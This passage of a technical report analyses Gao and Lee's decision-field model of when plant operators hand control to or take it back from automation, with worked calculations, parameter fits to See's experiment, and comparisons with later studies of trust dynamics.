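The operator leaves automatic control when the gap falls below −θ and returns to it when the gap rises above +θ, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.2. In decision field theory, the preference can reach either threshold from the start, and the first one it reaches determines the choice. An operator at a running plant is always in one mode or the other, so only one threshold matters at a time, and a gap above +θ has no effect while the automation is on.

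A higher threshold is also less helpful in a plant than in the example with payoffs. In that example, it led to better choices because the average advantage of automatic control stayed the same while the person deliberated. In a plant, capability may change during deliberation, so an operator who waits for stronger evidence may be relying on a faulty controller in the meantime.

### The six parameters

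The values in the table below are for operators who could hear a sound linked to the state of the plant. Gao and Lee set them partly by fitting them to the operators' behaviour.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | How slowly a belief follows capability that the operator can observe (1 means immediately) | 2 |
| b0 | How slowly a belief returns to its initial value when the operator cannot observe capability (1 means immediately) | 50 |
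| s | The fraction of the distance to the corresponding belief that trust and self-confidence cover at each step | 0.5 |
| σ² | The variance of the noise in trust, and of the noise in self-confidence | 0.1 as printed, but probably 0.01 |
| θ | How large the gap must become, in either direction, before the operator changes mode | 0.27 |
| z | The initial gap, with positive values for a bias towards automatic control | 0.3 |

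The printed variance of 0.1 seems to be a slip. Gao and Lee calculate the threshold as 1.9 × √(2σ²) and get 0.27, which requires a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and so a variance of 0.01. A variance of 0.1 would give a threshold of 0.85, which the gap could hardly reach on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because the threshold depends on the noise, Gao and Lee count only five free parameters. In the rules they took from decision field theory, the factor multiplying the square root grows with the time available for the decision. Gao and Lee used a constant instead because their operators had no time limit.

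Four of the six parameters come from decision field theory, and Gao and Lee added the other two, b1 and b0, to connect one decision to the next. The initial gap matters more here than in most uses of the original theory. Busemeyer and Diederich note that modellers usually start the preference at zero in those uses. Operators often arrive with an opinion of automation, and the mode they begin in affects what they learn.

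The steps in these equations have no fixed length. Decision field theory includes a time unit, the time a person needs to consider one pair of consequences before moving to the next. Gao and Lee left this unit out, so a prediction that an operator will take over "after four steps" can't be converted to seconds until a researcher decides how long a step lasts.

### A worked run

The following run is this report's own calculation from Gao and Lee's equations, without noise, not one of their simulations. It uses s = 0.5, b1 = 2 and θ = 0.27. The operator starts in automatic mode with trust of 1 and self-confidence of 0.7, an initial gap of 0.3. Self-confidence stays at 0.7, as it would if the operator's manual capability were 0.7 and the operator knew it.

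Just after step 0, a fault reduces the controller's capability from 1 to 0.2. At step 1, the belief falls halfway to 0.2, reaching 0.6, and trust falls halfway to that belief, reaching 0.8, so the gap is 0.1. The fault lasts until step 4, after which the controller works perfectly again in full view of the operator.

| Step | Capability since the last step | Believed capability | Trust | Gap | Mode with thresholds of ±0.27 | Mode under the plain gap rule |
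|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | Automatic | Manual |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.25 | Automatic | Manual |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.35 | Manual | Manual |
| 5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.488 | −0.213 | Manual | Manual |
| 6 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.65 | −0.05 | Manual | Manual |
| 7 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.778 | 0.078 | Manual | Automatic |
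| 8 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.866 | 0.166 | Manual | Automatic |
| 9 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.221 | Manual | Automatic |
| 10 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.255 | Manual | Automatic |
| 11 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.974 | 0.274 | Automatic | Automatic |

The operator takes over at step 4, although by step 1 they believe the controller performs worse than they do (0.6 against 0.7). Inertia in trust causes one step of the delay, since trust does not fall below 0.7 until step 2. The threshold causes the other two. If an observer asked the operator at step 3 to compare automatic and manual control, the operator would say that manual control was clearly better. The observer might then conclude that the operator was complacent or had not noticed the fault.

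A poorer display would make the delay much longer. With b1 at 10 and everything else the same, an operator facing a lasting fault would not take over until step 13.

The return to automatic control takes seven steps, even though trust and belief rise at the same rates as they fell. During the fault, the gap approaches 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, well below the lower threshold, so it crosses that threshold while still changing quickly. After the repair, the gap approaches 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, only just above the upper threshold, so it crosses late, when it is changing slowly. The different delays in this run come entirely from where the thresholds lie relative to the two values the gap approaches, but a researcher who watched only the operator's choices could easily conclude that trust falls quickly and recovers slowly.

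### Why the current mode persists

The operator is using automatic control at step 3, with a gap of −0.25, and manual control at step 9, with a gap of 0.221. Both choices contradict the plain gap rule, but they are consistent with the two-threshold rule, under which the operator stays in the current mode while the gap is between −0.27 and 0.27.

A household thermostat shows the same behaviour, which engineers call hysteresis. If it turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, then at 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. The inertia of trust is a separate source of persistence. It delays changes in the gap itself, so it would remain even if both thresholds were zero.

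*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025), a model of drivers, also combines gradually changing states with an on-or-off choice, but it uses a single threshold for each state. A driver whose trust is above their personal threshold uses the automation, whether or not they were using it a moment before. Any persistence in the driver's choices therefore has to come from the states changing slowly. In the worked run, a single trust threshold of 0.7 would give the same choices as the plain gap rule, with a takeover at step 2 and a return at step 7.

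The two thresholds increase the total loss of capability in the worked run. If the operator's actual manual capability is 0.7, each step with the faulty controller loses 0.5 compared with manual control, and each step in manual control after the repair loses 0.3 compared with automatic control. With the thresholds, the operator spends four steps with the faulty controller and seven in manual control after the repair, for a total loss of 4.1. Under the plain rule, the operator spends two and three steps respectively, for a total loss of 1.9.

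The thresholds help once the noise returns. With σ at 0.1 and normally distributed noise, the gap varies around its settled value with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the two modes are equally good, that value is zero, and an operator following the plain rule would change mode every third step on average. With thresholds of ±0.27, the gap must move at least 0.54 between changes, so changes are much rarer. An operator who has to press buttons and check settings at every change may well accept a slower response to faults in return for fewer changes.

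### An operator who never returns

In the worked run, the operator returned to automatic control because the gap was approaching 0.3, slightly more than the threshold. If manual control had gone well and self-confidence had settled at 0.75 instead of 0.7, the gap could not have exceeded 0.25, because without noise trust cannot exceed 1. The operator would then have stayed in manual mode permanently, even though the controller was now perfect, the operator could see that it was, and trust in it was almost complete.

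The operator returns after some delay if self-confidence is just below 0.73, but never returns if it is 0.73 or higher, so a small error in measuring self-confidence could reverse the prediction. The starting mode matters just as much. If two operators both have trust of 1 and self-confidence of 0.75, but one starts in automatic mode and the other in manual, neither has a reason to switch while their ratings stay the same. A researcher comparing them would find that they use different modes despite having the same attitudes.

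Adding noise to the model removes the sharp division between operators who return to automatic mode and those who do not. With the same σ of 0.1, once trust has recovered, the gap is above 0.27 in about 45% of steps, and the operator needs only one such step to return. The operator will then rarely leave automatic mode by chance, because the gap falls below −0.27 in fewer than one step in a thousand. Someone with self-confidence of 1 would have a settled gap of zero and would cross the upper threshold in only about 5% of steps. The model with noise therefore predicts that more confident operators will stay in manual mode longer.

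A threshold that fell over time would also let the operator change modes. In their 1992 paper, Busemeyer and Townsend allowed for this possibility, since waiting has disadvantages and resistance to acting may fade as deliberation goes on. They kept the threshold constant because they assumed deliberation was short. Gao and Lee also kept it constant, but their operators may spend many minutes in one mode. If the threshold fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, the operator with self-confidence of 0.75 would return to automatic control even without noise.

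## Fit to operators' behaviour, and the effect of hidden performance

### See's pasteurisation experiment

Gao and Lee tested their model on data from a 2002 dissertation by K. A. See, who later wrote the review *Trust in automation* with Lee. In See's experiment, 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant similar to Lee and Moray's and tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or having to reprocess any.

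Some operators heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and the others heard noise that carried no information about it. Every operator faced faults in both automatic and manual modes, and half had the automatic faults first. Each of the four resulting conditions had six operators.

Each person completed 38 trials of four minutes over three days. The first day consisted of training and six trials without faults. On the second day, operators completed six normal trials, then ten in which one mode had faults that grew larger as the trials went on. The third day repeated this pattern with faults in the other mode. Every trial began in automatic mode, and operators could change mode at any time. Gao and Lee modelled the last 28 trials: two normal, ten with faults, six normal and ten with faults.

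They ran 100 simulated operators through the same trials and based each mode's capability only on the size of its fault. All the simulated operators in a condition had the same parameter values, so only noise made their behaviour differ.

### How closely the simulated operators matched

For each trial, Gao and Lee compared the percentages of real and simulated operators who used automatic control for all, part or none of it. They measured the fit by the percentage of variance explained, which would be 100% if the two sets of figures were identical. They also checked whether simulated trust and self-confidence rose and fell with the real operators' average ratings.

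| Condition | Variance in reliance explained | Correlation for trust | Correlation for self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, automatic faults first | 74% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Sound, automatic faults first | 77% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Noise, manual faults first | 77% | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Sound, manual faults first | 79% | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The low value of 0.47 comes largely from one operator, whose self-confidence collapsed when the fault began. In a group of six, one person can change the average a lot. A correlation also ignores differences in level, so a model that always predicted trust 0.2 too high could still have a correlation of 1.

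In the condition where manual faults came first, operators' self-confidence dipped only slightly during those faults. Later it rose by much more, when faults in the automatic controller led people to work by hand. The simulated operators showed the same pattern, apparently because they began by underrating their manual skill and could discover the mistake only by taking over.

The model also reproduced the S-shaped relation between the gap and the use of automation that Lee and Moray had found. Gao and Lee fitted this curve to the simulated operators:

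% automatic = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (gap + 0.09)))

The curve gives 25% automatic control at a gap of −0.3, 61% at zero and 88% at 0.3. Use exceeds 50% at a gap of zero because the simulated operators started with a bias towards automation. The curve explains 97% of the variance in the model's own output. This fit confirms that the model generates the right kind of curve, but a threshold combined with noise would tend to do that anyway.

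### Which parameters carry the fit

Gao and Lee changed one parameter at a time in the condition that had sound and began with manual faults, where the chosen values explained 79% of the variance.

| Parameter | Value used | Fit with other values |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (θ) | 0.27 | 6% at 0; 4% at 0.7 |
| Initial gap (z) | 0.3 | 75% at −0.8; 77% at 0; 29% at 0.8 |
| Slowness of belief when performance is visible (b1) | 2 | 80% at 1; 35% at 100 |
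| Speed of trust and self-confidence (s) | 0.5 | 38% at 0; 77% at 1 |
| Noise (σ², as printed) | 0.1 | 48% at 0; 65% at 1 |

The threshold matters most. When it is zero, the simulated operators switch modes repeatedly within a trial, whereas the real operators mostly stayed in one mode for all four minutes. When it is 0.7, no simulated operator leaves the starting mode. Gao and Lee calculated the 0.7 as 5√(2σ²), which implies that the printed 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise, not its variance. Their chosen threshold of 0.27 implies the same.

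Removing inertia from trust, by setting s to 1 so that trust equals the latest belief plus noise, lowers the fit by only two points. Belief still lags behind capability in that run, because b1 is 2. Removing the lag from belief instead, by setting b1 to 1, improves the fit by a point. Gao and Lee rejected that value because the plant's display was not perfectly transparent, which is a reasonable argument but is not based on the fit. They report no run with both delays removed. See's data therefore give little reason to prefer a model with slow trust to one with slow belief, although they count against a model in which people hardly respond to faults.

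Without noise, all 100 simulated operators are identical and change mode together, so the fit falls to 48%. Real operators changed at different times. In the model, this variation comes from random fluctuation within each person, but lasting differences between people, which were very large at Tsukuba, would spread the changes out in much the same way. To separate the two explanations, a modeller would have to fit each operator individually and check whether the same people always switched early.

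The parameter b0, which controls what happens to a belief when the operator has no new evidence, hardly affected the fit. Compared with values of 1 and 10 billion, the chosen value of 50 improved the fit by 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three. Gao and Lee kept the parameter because they expected it to matter in other settings.

### What a good fit is worth

Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit* that psychologists are mistaken when they present a close fit as evidence that a model is right, as they often do. A reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not fit, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether the theory could have fitted every plausible result. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, they reduce this to the condition that a fit means something only if the theory might plausibly have failed.

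The fits in the table above fail at thresholds of 0 and 0.7, which means that the data constrain the threshold. The failures also show that the same equations can produce constant switching, no switching, or switching that follows the faults. If See's operators had behaved in any of these ways, a parameter search would probably have found values to match. Operators who moved towards a controller as its visible faults grew would have been much harder to fit, but hardly any theory of reliance predicts that behaviour.

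The data are also coarse, because with six people in a condition, each person accounts for about 17 percentage points. If one operator takes over a trial earlier than another, the observed distribution jumps by that amount, so a model could describe the process correctly and still not match the data.

Gao and Lee started from the rules of decision field theory but chose several parameter values by a heuristic search, judging them by their fit to these same data. The 74% to 79% therefore shows how well the model can be made to match See's operators, but how well it would predict new operators is unknown. The tuning was somewhat limited because one set of values had to serve both orders of faults and the value of s came from Lee and Moray's 1992 study, although the choice of s turned out to matter little.

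Gao and Lee cite Roberts and Pashler and accept that their fit is not a sufficient test. They defend the model by arguing that each parameter stands for a specific psychological process, and that five free parameters are relatively few for a model of reliance, trust and self-confidence. But they chose the factor of 1.9 that links the threshold to the noise by trying out simulations, so it was in effect a sixth free parameter. For the noise condition, they also set b1 to 10 instead of 2 and σ² to 0.2 instead of 0.1.

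The number of parameters is only a rough guide to flexibility, since changing the threshold alone can move the fit from 79% to 4%. A comparison with rival models would be more informative. Gao and Lee discuss several, including a neural network model of complacency by Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky, but do not report how well any of them fits See's data. Even a crude rule, such as "take over when the fault exceeds a certain size", would have been a useful baseline. Gao and Lee could also have set the parameters using only the operators who had automatic faults first, and then predicted what the others did.

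### Visible and hidden performance

In the table of fits, a strong initial bias towards manual control barely lowers the fit (75%), but an equally strong bias towards automatic control lowers it sharply (29%). The difference arises from what the simulated operators can see.

Gao and Lee treated the performance of the automatic controller in See's plant as visible, because every trial began in automatic mode and the fault did not change within a trial. Operators could therefore always see how well the controller performed before they switched it off. Manual performance was hidden, because operators could judge it only by taking over. A simulated operator who starts out believing that the automation's capability is only 0.2 therefore soon corrects this belief, but one who starts with the same low opinion of their own skill learns nothing about it while the automation is on. Their self-confidence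 stays near 0.2, so even if trust fell to zero, trust minus self-confidence would be −0.2, short of the −0.27 needed to take over. Unless noise pushes the difference past that threshold, they leave the automation on during every automatic fault.

In a separate simulation, Gao and Lee varied only whether the automation's performance was hidden or visible. The automatic controller outperformed manual control except during faults, when it did worse. Manual capability was constant and always visible. They set b1 to 1, so that operators who could see a mode learned its capability immediately, and took the other parameters from the sound condition.

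The two groups of simulated operators abandoned the controller at the same rate when it failed, because both were using it and could see the fault. After the repair, operators who could see the controller while it was idle were slow to return to it because of the inertia of trust and the threshold, and those who could not see it were even slower.

### The worked run with a hidden controller

The earlier worked run shows where that extra delay comes from. The operator took over at step 4 with a believed capability of 0.25, trust of 0.35 and self-confidence of 0.7. The controller then recovered while the operator could see its performance, and the operator went back to it seven steps later.

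Now suppose the operator cannot see the controller once it is off. The figures below are calculated here from Gao and Lee's equations, without noise, and do not come from their simulations. With b0 at 50, belief drifts back towards its initial value of 1 slowly, reaching only 0.90 after 100 steps. Trust overtakes self-confidence after 47 steps, but the operator does not act until the gap exceeds 0.27, after 161 steps. By then the operator has lost 0.3 of capability at every step, or 48.3 in total, compared with 2.1 when the controller was visible.

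The outcome depends almost entirely on b0:

| What the operator believes while the controller is off | Steps from takeover to return, controller repaired | Steps from takeover to return, controller still faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follows what the operator sees (visible, b1 = 2) | 7 | Never |
| Returns to 1 immediately (hidden, b0 = 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Drifts slowly back to 1 (hidden, b0 = 50) | 161 | 161 |
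| Stays at 0.25 (hidden, b0 extremely large) | Never | Never |

With b0 at 1, the operator who can't see the controller returns sooner than the one who can, because belief jumps to 1 instead of rising gradually. So hidden performance slows recovery in the model only if b0 is large enough, and See's data provide almost no information about its size. Gao and Lee had treated the automation in that experiment as visible, so b0 affected only beliefs about manual control.

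The figure of 161 steps is also sensitive to small changes. Trust of 1 would give a gap of 0.3, barely above the threshold, so the last small increase in trust takes up most of the wait. With noise at a standard deviation of 0.1, a chance fluctuation would typically bring the operator back after roughly 50 steps, compared with about 5 if the controller were visible. The model's steps have no fixed length, but if each of See's four-minute trials contained ten of them, 50 steps would take 20 minutes and 161 would take more than an hour.

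### Whether belief drifts back without evidence

The last column of the table shows the assumption's weakness. When the controller is hidden, the operator returns to it at the same time whether or not it has been repaired, because a repair they cannot see does not change their belief. They return because they have forgotten the fault. If the controller is still broken, they discover this, take over again and begin to forget once more. With b0 at 1, such an operator would end up using a permanently broken controller for four steps in every nine.

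Some drift is plausible, because an operator who has worked with good controllers for years may come to regard one bad hour as an exception, and people in a real plant expect somebody to fix a fault. But an expected repair depends on things like the maintenance schedule, which a constant rate of forgetting doesn't represent. The direction of the drift also depends on the operator's initial belief in the controller. If that belief was 0.5, it would drift back to 0.5, and an operator with self-confidence at 0.7 would never return to using the controller.

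Research on learning from experience usually assumes instead that people stop learning about an option when they avoid it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) describes the resulting bias as the "hot stove effect", a name from work by Jerker Denrell and James March. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it avoid it, so their mistake can last. The effect also applies to online reviews. Shoppers avoid products with poor reviews, so few of them buy the product and write a better review. The last row of the worked run, where belief stays at 0.25, corresponds to this effect.

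An experiment described in Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse* fits neither assumption well. The reliability of an automated aid rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, and nobody told the participants whether the aid had been right. Their trust fell throughout, even after the aid had become perfect. The post suggests that people who had met a bad aid stopped checking it and so never noticed the improvement. But if they had stopped learning about the aid, drift would have moved their trust back towards its starting point, and a frozen belief would have kept it level.

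Real operators can also switch the controller on for a minute to see whether it works, which the model does not allow. Muir and Moray found that operators watched the automation more when they trusted it less, so such tests may well be common where they are easy and safe. Operators who test this way seem better described as remembering the fault and checking the controller occasionally than as gradually forgetting the fault. How soon they return to automatic control would then depend mainly on how often they test it.

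### Conflicting findings on recovery

Gao and Lee proposed hidden performance to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust did not recover fully after a pump fault ended. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, and Victor Riley in 1994, found that participants resumed using automation as soon as it recovered. Gao and Lee suggested that operators who had switched to manual control could not see the pump's performance, while participants in the other studies could see the automation improve.

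The explanation is less convincing for the pump than it first appears. Yang and colleagues describe the fault as a failure to respond accurately. A pump with that fault would presumably respond inaccurately under manual control too, so an operator working by hand could see when it had recovered. The studies also measured different things. Under the gap rule, trust only has to exceed self-confidence by the threshold for operators to resume using automation, so the same person might return promptly to automatic control before their trust has fully recovered.

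*How Can I Trust You* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a more recent driving study, found full recovery. Forty people watched videos in a simulator while the car drove itself. In one drive the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust, rated from 1 to 7, fell after the first swerve. Among the 20 drivers whose car swerved early in the drive, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it eventually recovered completely. Drivers who left the system on could watch it hold its lane again, so the result is what the model predicts for visible performance. But the study did not compare them with drivers who had taken over and could no longer see what the system would have done.

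### Direct tests of visibility

A direct test would give two groups the same automation with the same faults, and show only one group how the automation would have performed while it was off. The closest experiment, by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning and summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, concerns trust in people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. One group learned whether a stranger was trustworthy only if they had chosen to trust that person, a second group learned it whatever they chose, and a third received no feedback.

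Participants generally underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who received feedback regardless of their choice became less cynical than the other two groups. Seeing the results of the option they had rejected therefore corrected a mistaken belief, as both Gao and Lee's model and the hot stove effect predict. The experiment can't show whether beliefs drift or stay frozen, because participants started out pessimistic, and drifting back to their initial belief would have left them just as cynical.

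Experiments with automation have been less encouraging. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with recommendations from an automated assistant. They learned the right answer after every trial, so they could see how often the assistant was right. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust did not follow either change. The group that started with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout, with no sign that the difference between the groups shrank or reversed as one assistant improved and the other got worse.

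This does not fit well with a model in which visible performance drives belief and belief drives trust. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback may have stabilised trust, since trust had declined in earlier work without feedback. But their experiment had no group without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. In a related experiment by Holland, Perry and Neyedli, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), trust also stayed flat whether reliability rose or fell.

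A small experiment suggests that, in Gao and Lee's terms, a better display may speed up changes in belief without changing trust. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, had two groups of ten people identify targets with the help of automation whose reliability changed. One group received feedback on the automation's performance and the other on their own. Feedback on the automation helped people update their estimates of its reliability in time, especially when the change was large and long-lasting, but it did not affect their trust ratings or their task performance. With ten people in each group, Sarter and Lu could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

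## How trust and self-confidence change with experience

In Gao and Lee's model, trust and self-confidence change at the same rate after good performance as after bad, and only manual performance affects self-confidence. See's data could barely test these assumptions, but experiments in which people give ratings every few trials, or after every trial, provide better evidence.

### Gradual change or occasional jumps

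Trust appears to change gradually when averaged over many people, as in Lee's finding that the effect of faults lingered. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described below, a single outcome moved trust by only one to five points out of 100.

Individual ratings, by contrast, usually stay the same from one trial to the next. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. This rating corresponds to believed capability in Gao and Lee's model. It did not change in 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%, including those with no change.

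If one person in three moves their rating nine points and the other two don't change theirs, the average moves three points, just as it would if everyone had moved three. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in people's ratings with those of an ideal learner who follows the rules of probability. Across all trials, people moved about half as far as this learner (a slope of 0.494). On trials where they changed their rating, they moved almost as far (0.949), although selecting only those trials is bound to raise the figure. People were more likely to change their rating when the outcome was further from what they had believed.

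Beliefs may have changed even when the ratings did not. Someone whose estimate shifts from 80 to 81 may not bother to move the slider, and Biswas and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish this from an unchanged belief in their data.

### Larger losses than gains

People usually lose more trust when automation fails than they gain when it succeeds, a pattern researchers call negativity bias. Yang and colleagues measured it with 75 people who memorised images and then, in each of 40 trials, tried to pick the one they had seen from a pair. They chose from memory, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

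| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One wrong recommendation lowered trust about as much as three correct ones raised it. In the two comparisons where only the aid's correctness differed, the drop exceeded the rise by 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

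However, a failure can change trust more than a success does even when the rate, s, is the same for both. Suppose trust is at 70, s is 0.05, and a success counts as evidence of 100 and a failure as evidence of 0. A failure then lowers trust by 5% of 70, or 3.5 points, and a success raises it by 5% of the remaining 30, or 1.5 points. Average trust at the end of the experiment was about 70, so equal rates would produce most of the difference in the table.

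The final levels of trust are a better reason to doubt that trust rises and falls at equal rates. If the rates were equal, trust should settle near the aid's reliability, but after 40 trials it averaged 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 for aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. If trust had settled by then, it must have fallen between 1.4 and 2 times as fast as it rose. This estimate assumes that a trust rating of 70 means "right 70% of the time", which is doubtful because the scale runs from no trust to complete trust.

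Comparing raw changes in trust can be misleading. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a robot that delivered construction materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and then fell to 57.0 after a failure. The fall was much larger in points, but if the scale runs from 0 to 100, trust rose 32% of the way to the top after the success and fell only 25% of the way to the bottom after the failure. The robot also displayed a happy face after succeeding, which may have contributed to the rise.

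The bias can reverse. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted separate learning rates to people who saw an AI system's answers and stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, people's baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than after correct ones (0.29). When it was underconfident, the rates were 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after correct ones. People apparently learned most from outcomes that showed how the AI's confidence was misleading, so a modeller cannot assume that wrong answers always have the larger learning rate.

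The way trust recovers after a bad event is stronger evidence against a single rate. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, showed people an automated car passing through ten intersections. The car braked late and hard at some of them. Among the 138 people in the main analysis, trust grew more slowly after such an event than it had at the start of the drive. If the rate were fixed, trust would generally grow faster from a lower level, because it would have further to rise.

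In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust changed in the opposite direction from usual, falling after a block without errors and rising after people had experienced failures. Both changes were fairly large, each accounting for about 20% of the variance left after other effects (partial eta squared of 0.20). People may have been getting used to the robot, which would change their ratings whatever it did.

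Yang and colleagues' table also shows that trust depends on more than the automation's performance. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 points when it had been right (d = 0.53). A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong (d = 0.36). Gao and Lee's equation for trust has no term for the person's own answer or the final answer.

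### An update with separate rates

Giving good and bad outcomes their own rates is a simple repair. Let u be the rate for evidence above current trust, and d the rate for evidence below it:

If the input is above T(n − 1): T(n) = T(n − 1) + u × (input − T(n − 1))

If the input is below T(n − 1): T(n) = T(n − 1) + d × (input − T(n − 1))

A modeller can change the equation for believed capability in the same way. If each success counts as 1, each failure as 0, and successes occur at random with probability r, average trust settles at:

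r × u / (r × u + (1 − r) × d)

When u equals d, this is r, the true success rate. When d is larger than u, it is lower than r, unless the automation always succeeds or always fails.

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) predict trust from two running totals, one for good experience and one for bad. Predicted trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. A success adds a fixed amount to the good total, and a failure adds a different amount to the bad one. As the totals grow, each new outcome changes predicted trust less, so it stabilises.

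The table below shows trust in an automatic controller that alternates between success and failure, so its true success rate is 0.5. Trust starts at 0.5 in every column. The equal-rate column uses a rate of 0.1 for both outcomes, and the next uses 0.1 for successes and 0.25 for failures. The last column uses amounts from one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, with both totals starting at 50.

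| Trial | Outcome | Equal rates | Separate rates | Guo and Yang's totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.583 |
| 2 | Failure | 0.495 | 0.413 | 0.412 |
| 3 | Success | 0.546 | 0.471 | 0.474 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.491 | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| 19 | Success | 0.530 | 0.315 | 0.333 |
| 20 | Failure | 0.477 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Eventually | Alternating | 0.526 and 0.474 | 0.308 and 0.231 | 0.286 |

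After ten successes and ten failures, equal rates leave trust close to 0.5, while separate rates and Guo and Yang's model (the last two columns) leave it well below that. For an operator with self-confidence of 0.4, trust would therefore exceed self-confidence under equal rates but fall below it under the other two, even with the same controller and the same history. As experience accumulates, each outcome can keep moving trust by nearly 0.08 indefinitely under separate rates, while the movements in Guo and Yang's model shrink towards zero.

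Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who searched for threats with the help of four imperfect drones over 100 trials. Its typical error in predicting trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than that of earlier models, including the time-series model from Lee and Moray's experiment. For most people, the fitted amount was larger for a failure than for a success. Guo and Yang set each person's parameters using some of that person's own trust ratings, so the error would probably be larger for someone who had given none.

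The model can make trust too stable, though. If an operator's totals start at 50 and the controller works 90% of the time, three failures in a row after ten trials would bring trust below 0.5, but after 100 trials it would take 27. A real operator would surely suspect a fault much sooner. Guo and Yang assume constant reliability, and the model suits that case better than a controller that breaks down.

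Evidence that trust stabilises is also somewhat stronger when automation succeeds than when it fails. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, people worked with a robot through five steps. Their trust rose significantly only between the first two steps if the robot always succeeded, but kept falling at most steps if it always failed.

Some people's trust may never settle. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", who update roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators", whose trust swings, and "disbelievers", whose trust stays low. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) used the same three types in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. In their study, disbelievers expected less of the robot than the other groups did, and oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. Using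 one set of rates for everybody would misrepresent all three types.

### When reliability changes over 300 trials

The Dalhousie experiment in which trust fell while an aid improved, published in *Human Factors* in 2024, is a harder test of these updates because reliability kept changing. Participants did the orange-or-blue task without feedback, and the aid's reliability changed by 10 percentage points after every 50 trials. It improved from 50% to 100% for 53 people and deteriorated from 100% to 50% for another 45. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* reports that trust fell in both groups, though only after a delay in the group whose aid got worse. The difference between the two groups' patterns over time was modest (partial eta squared of 0.042).

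In a second experiment, 49 people began with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Their trust rose until the aid became perfect, then levelled off. Starting with a poor aid therefore seems to have kept the other group from noticing, or believing, that it had improved.

The lack of feedback may partly explain this. People who do not know the right answer may judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. Someone who is right in 70% of trials would disagree with a perfect aid in the other 30%, and might count each disagreement as the aid's mistake. The aid's apparent reliability would then rise only from 50% to 70% as its real reliability rose from 50% to 100%. If the person's initial trust was above 70%, it could fall throughout.

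Feedback removed this difficulty in Holland and Neyedli's 2025 experiment, yet trust still did not follow reliability. The group that started with the perfect assistant reported higher trust, and the difference accounts for about 6% of the variance. This difference is less certain than it looks, because the reported test seems to treat one person's repeated ratings as if they came from different people. The test has 452 degrees of freedom, but 80 people in two groups allow only 78.

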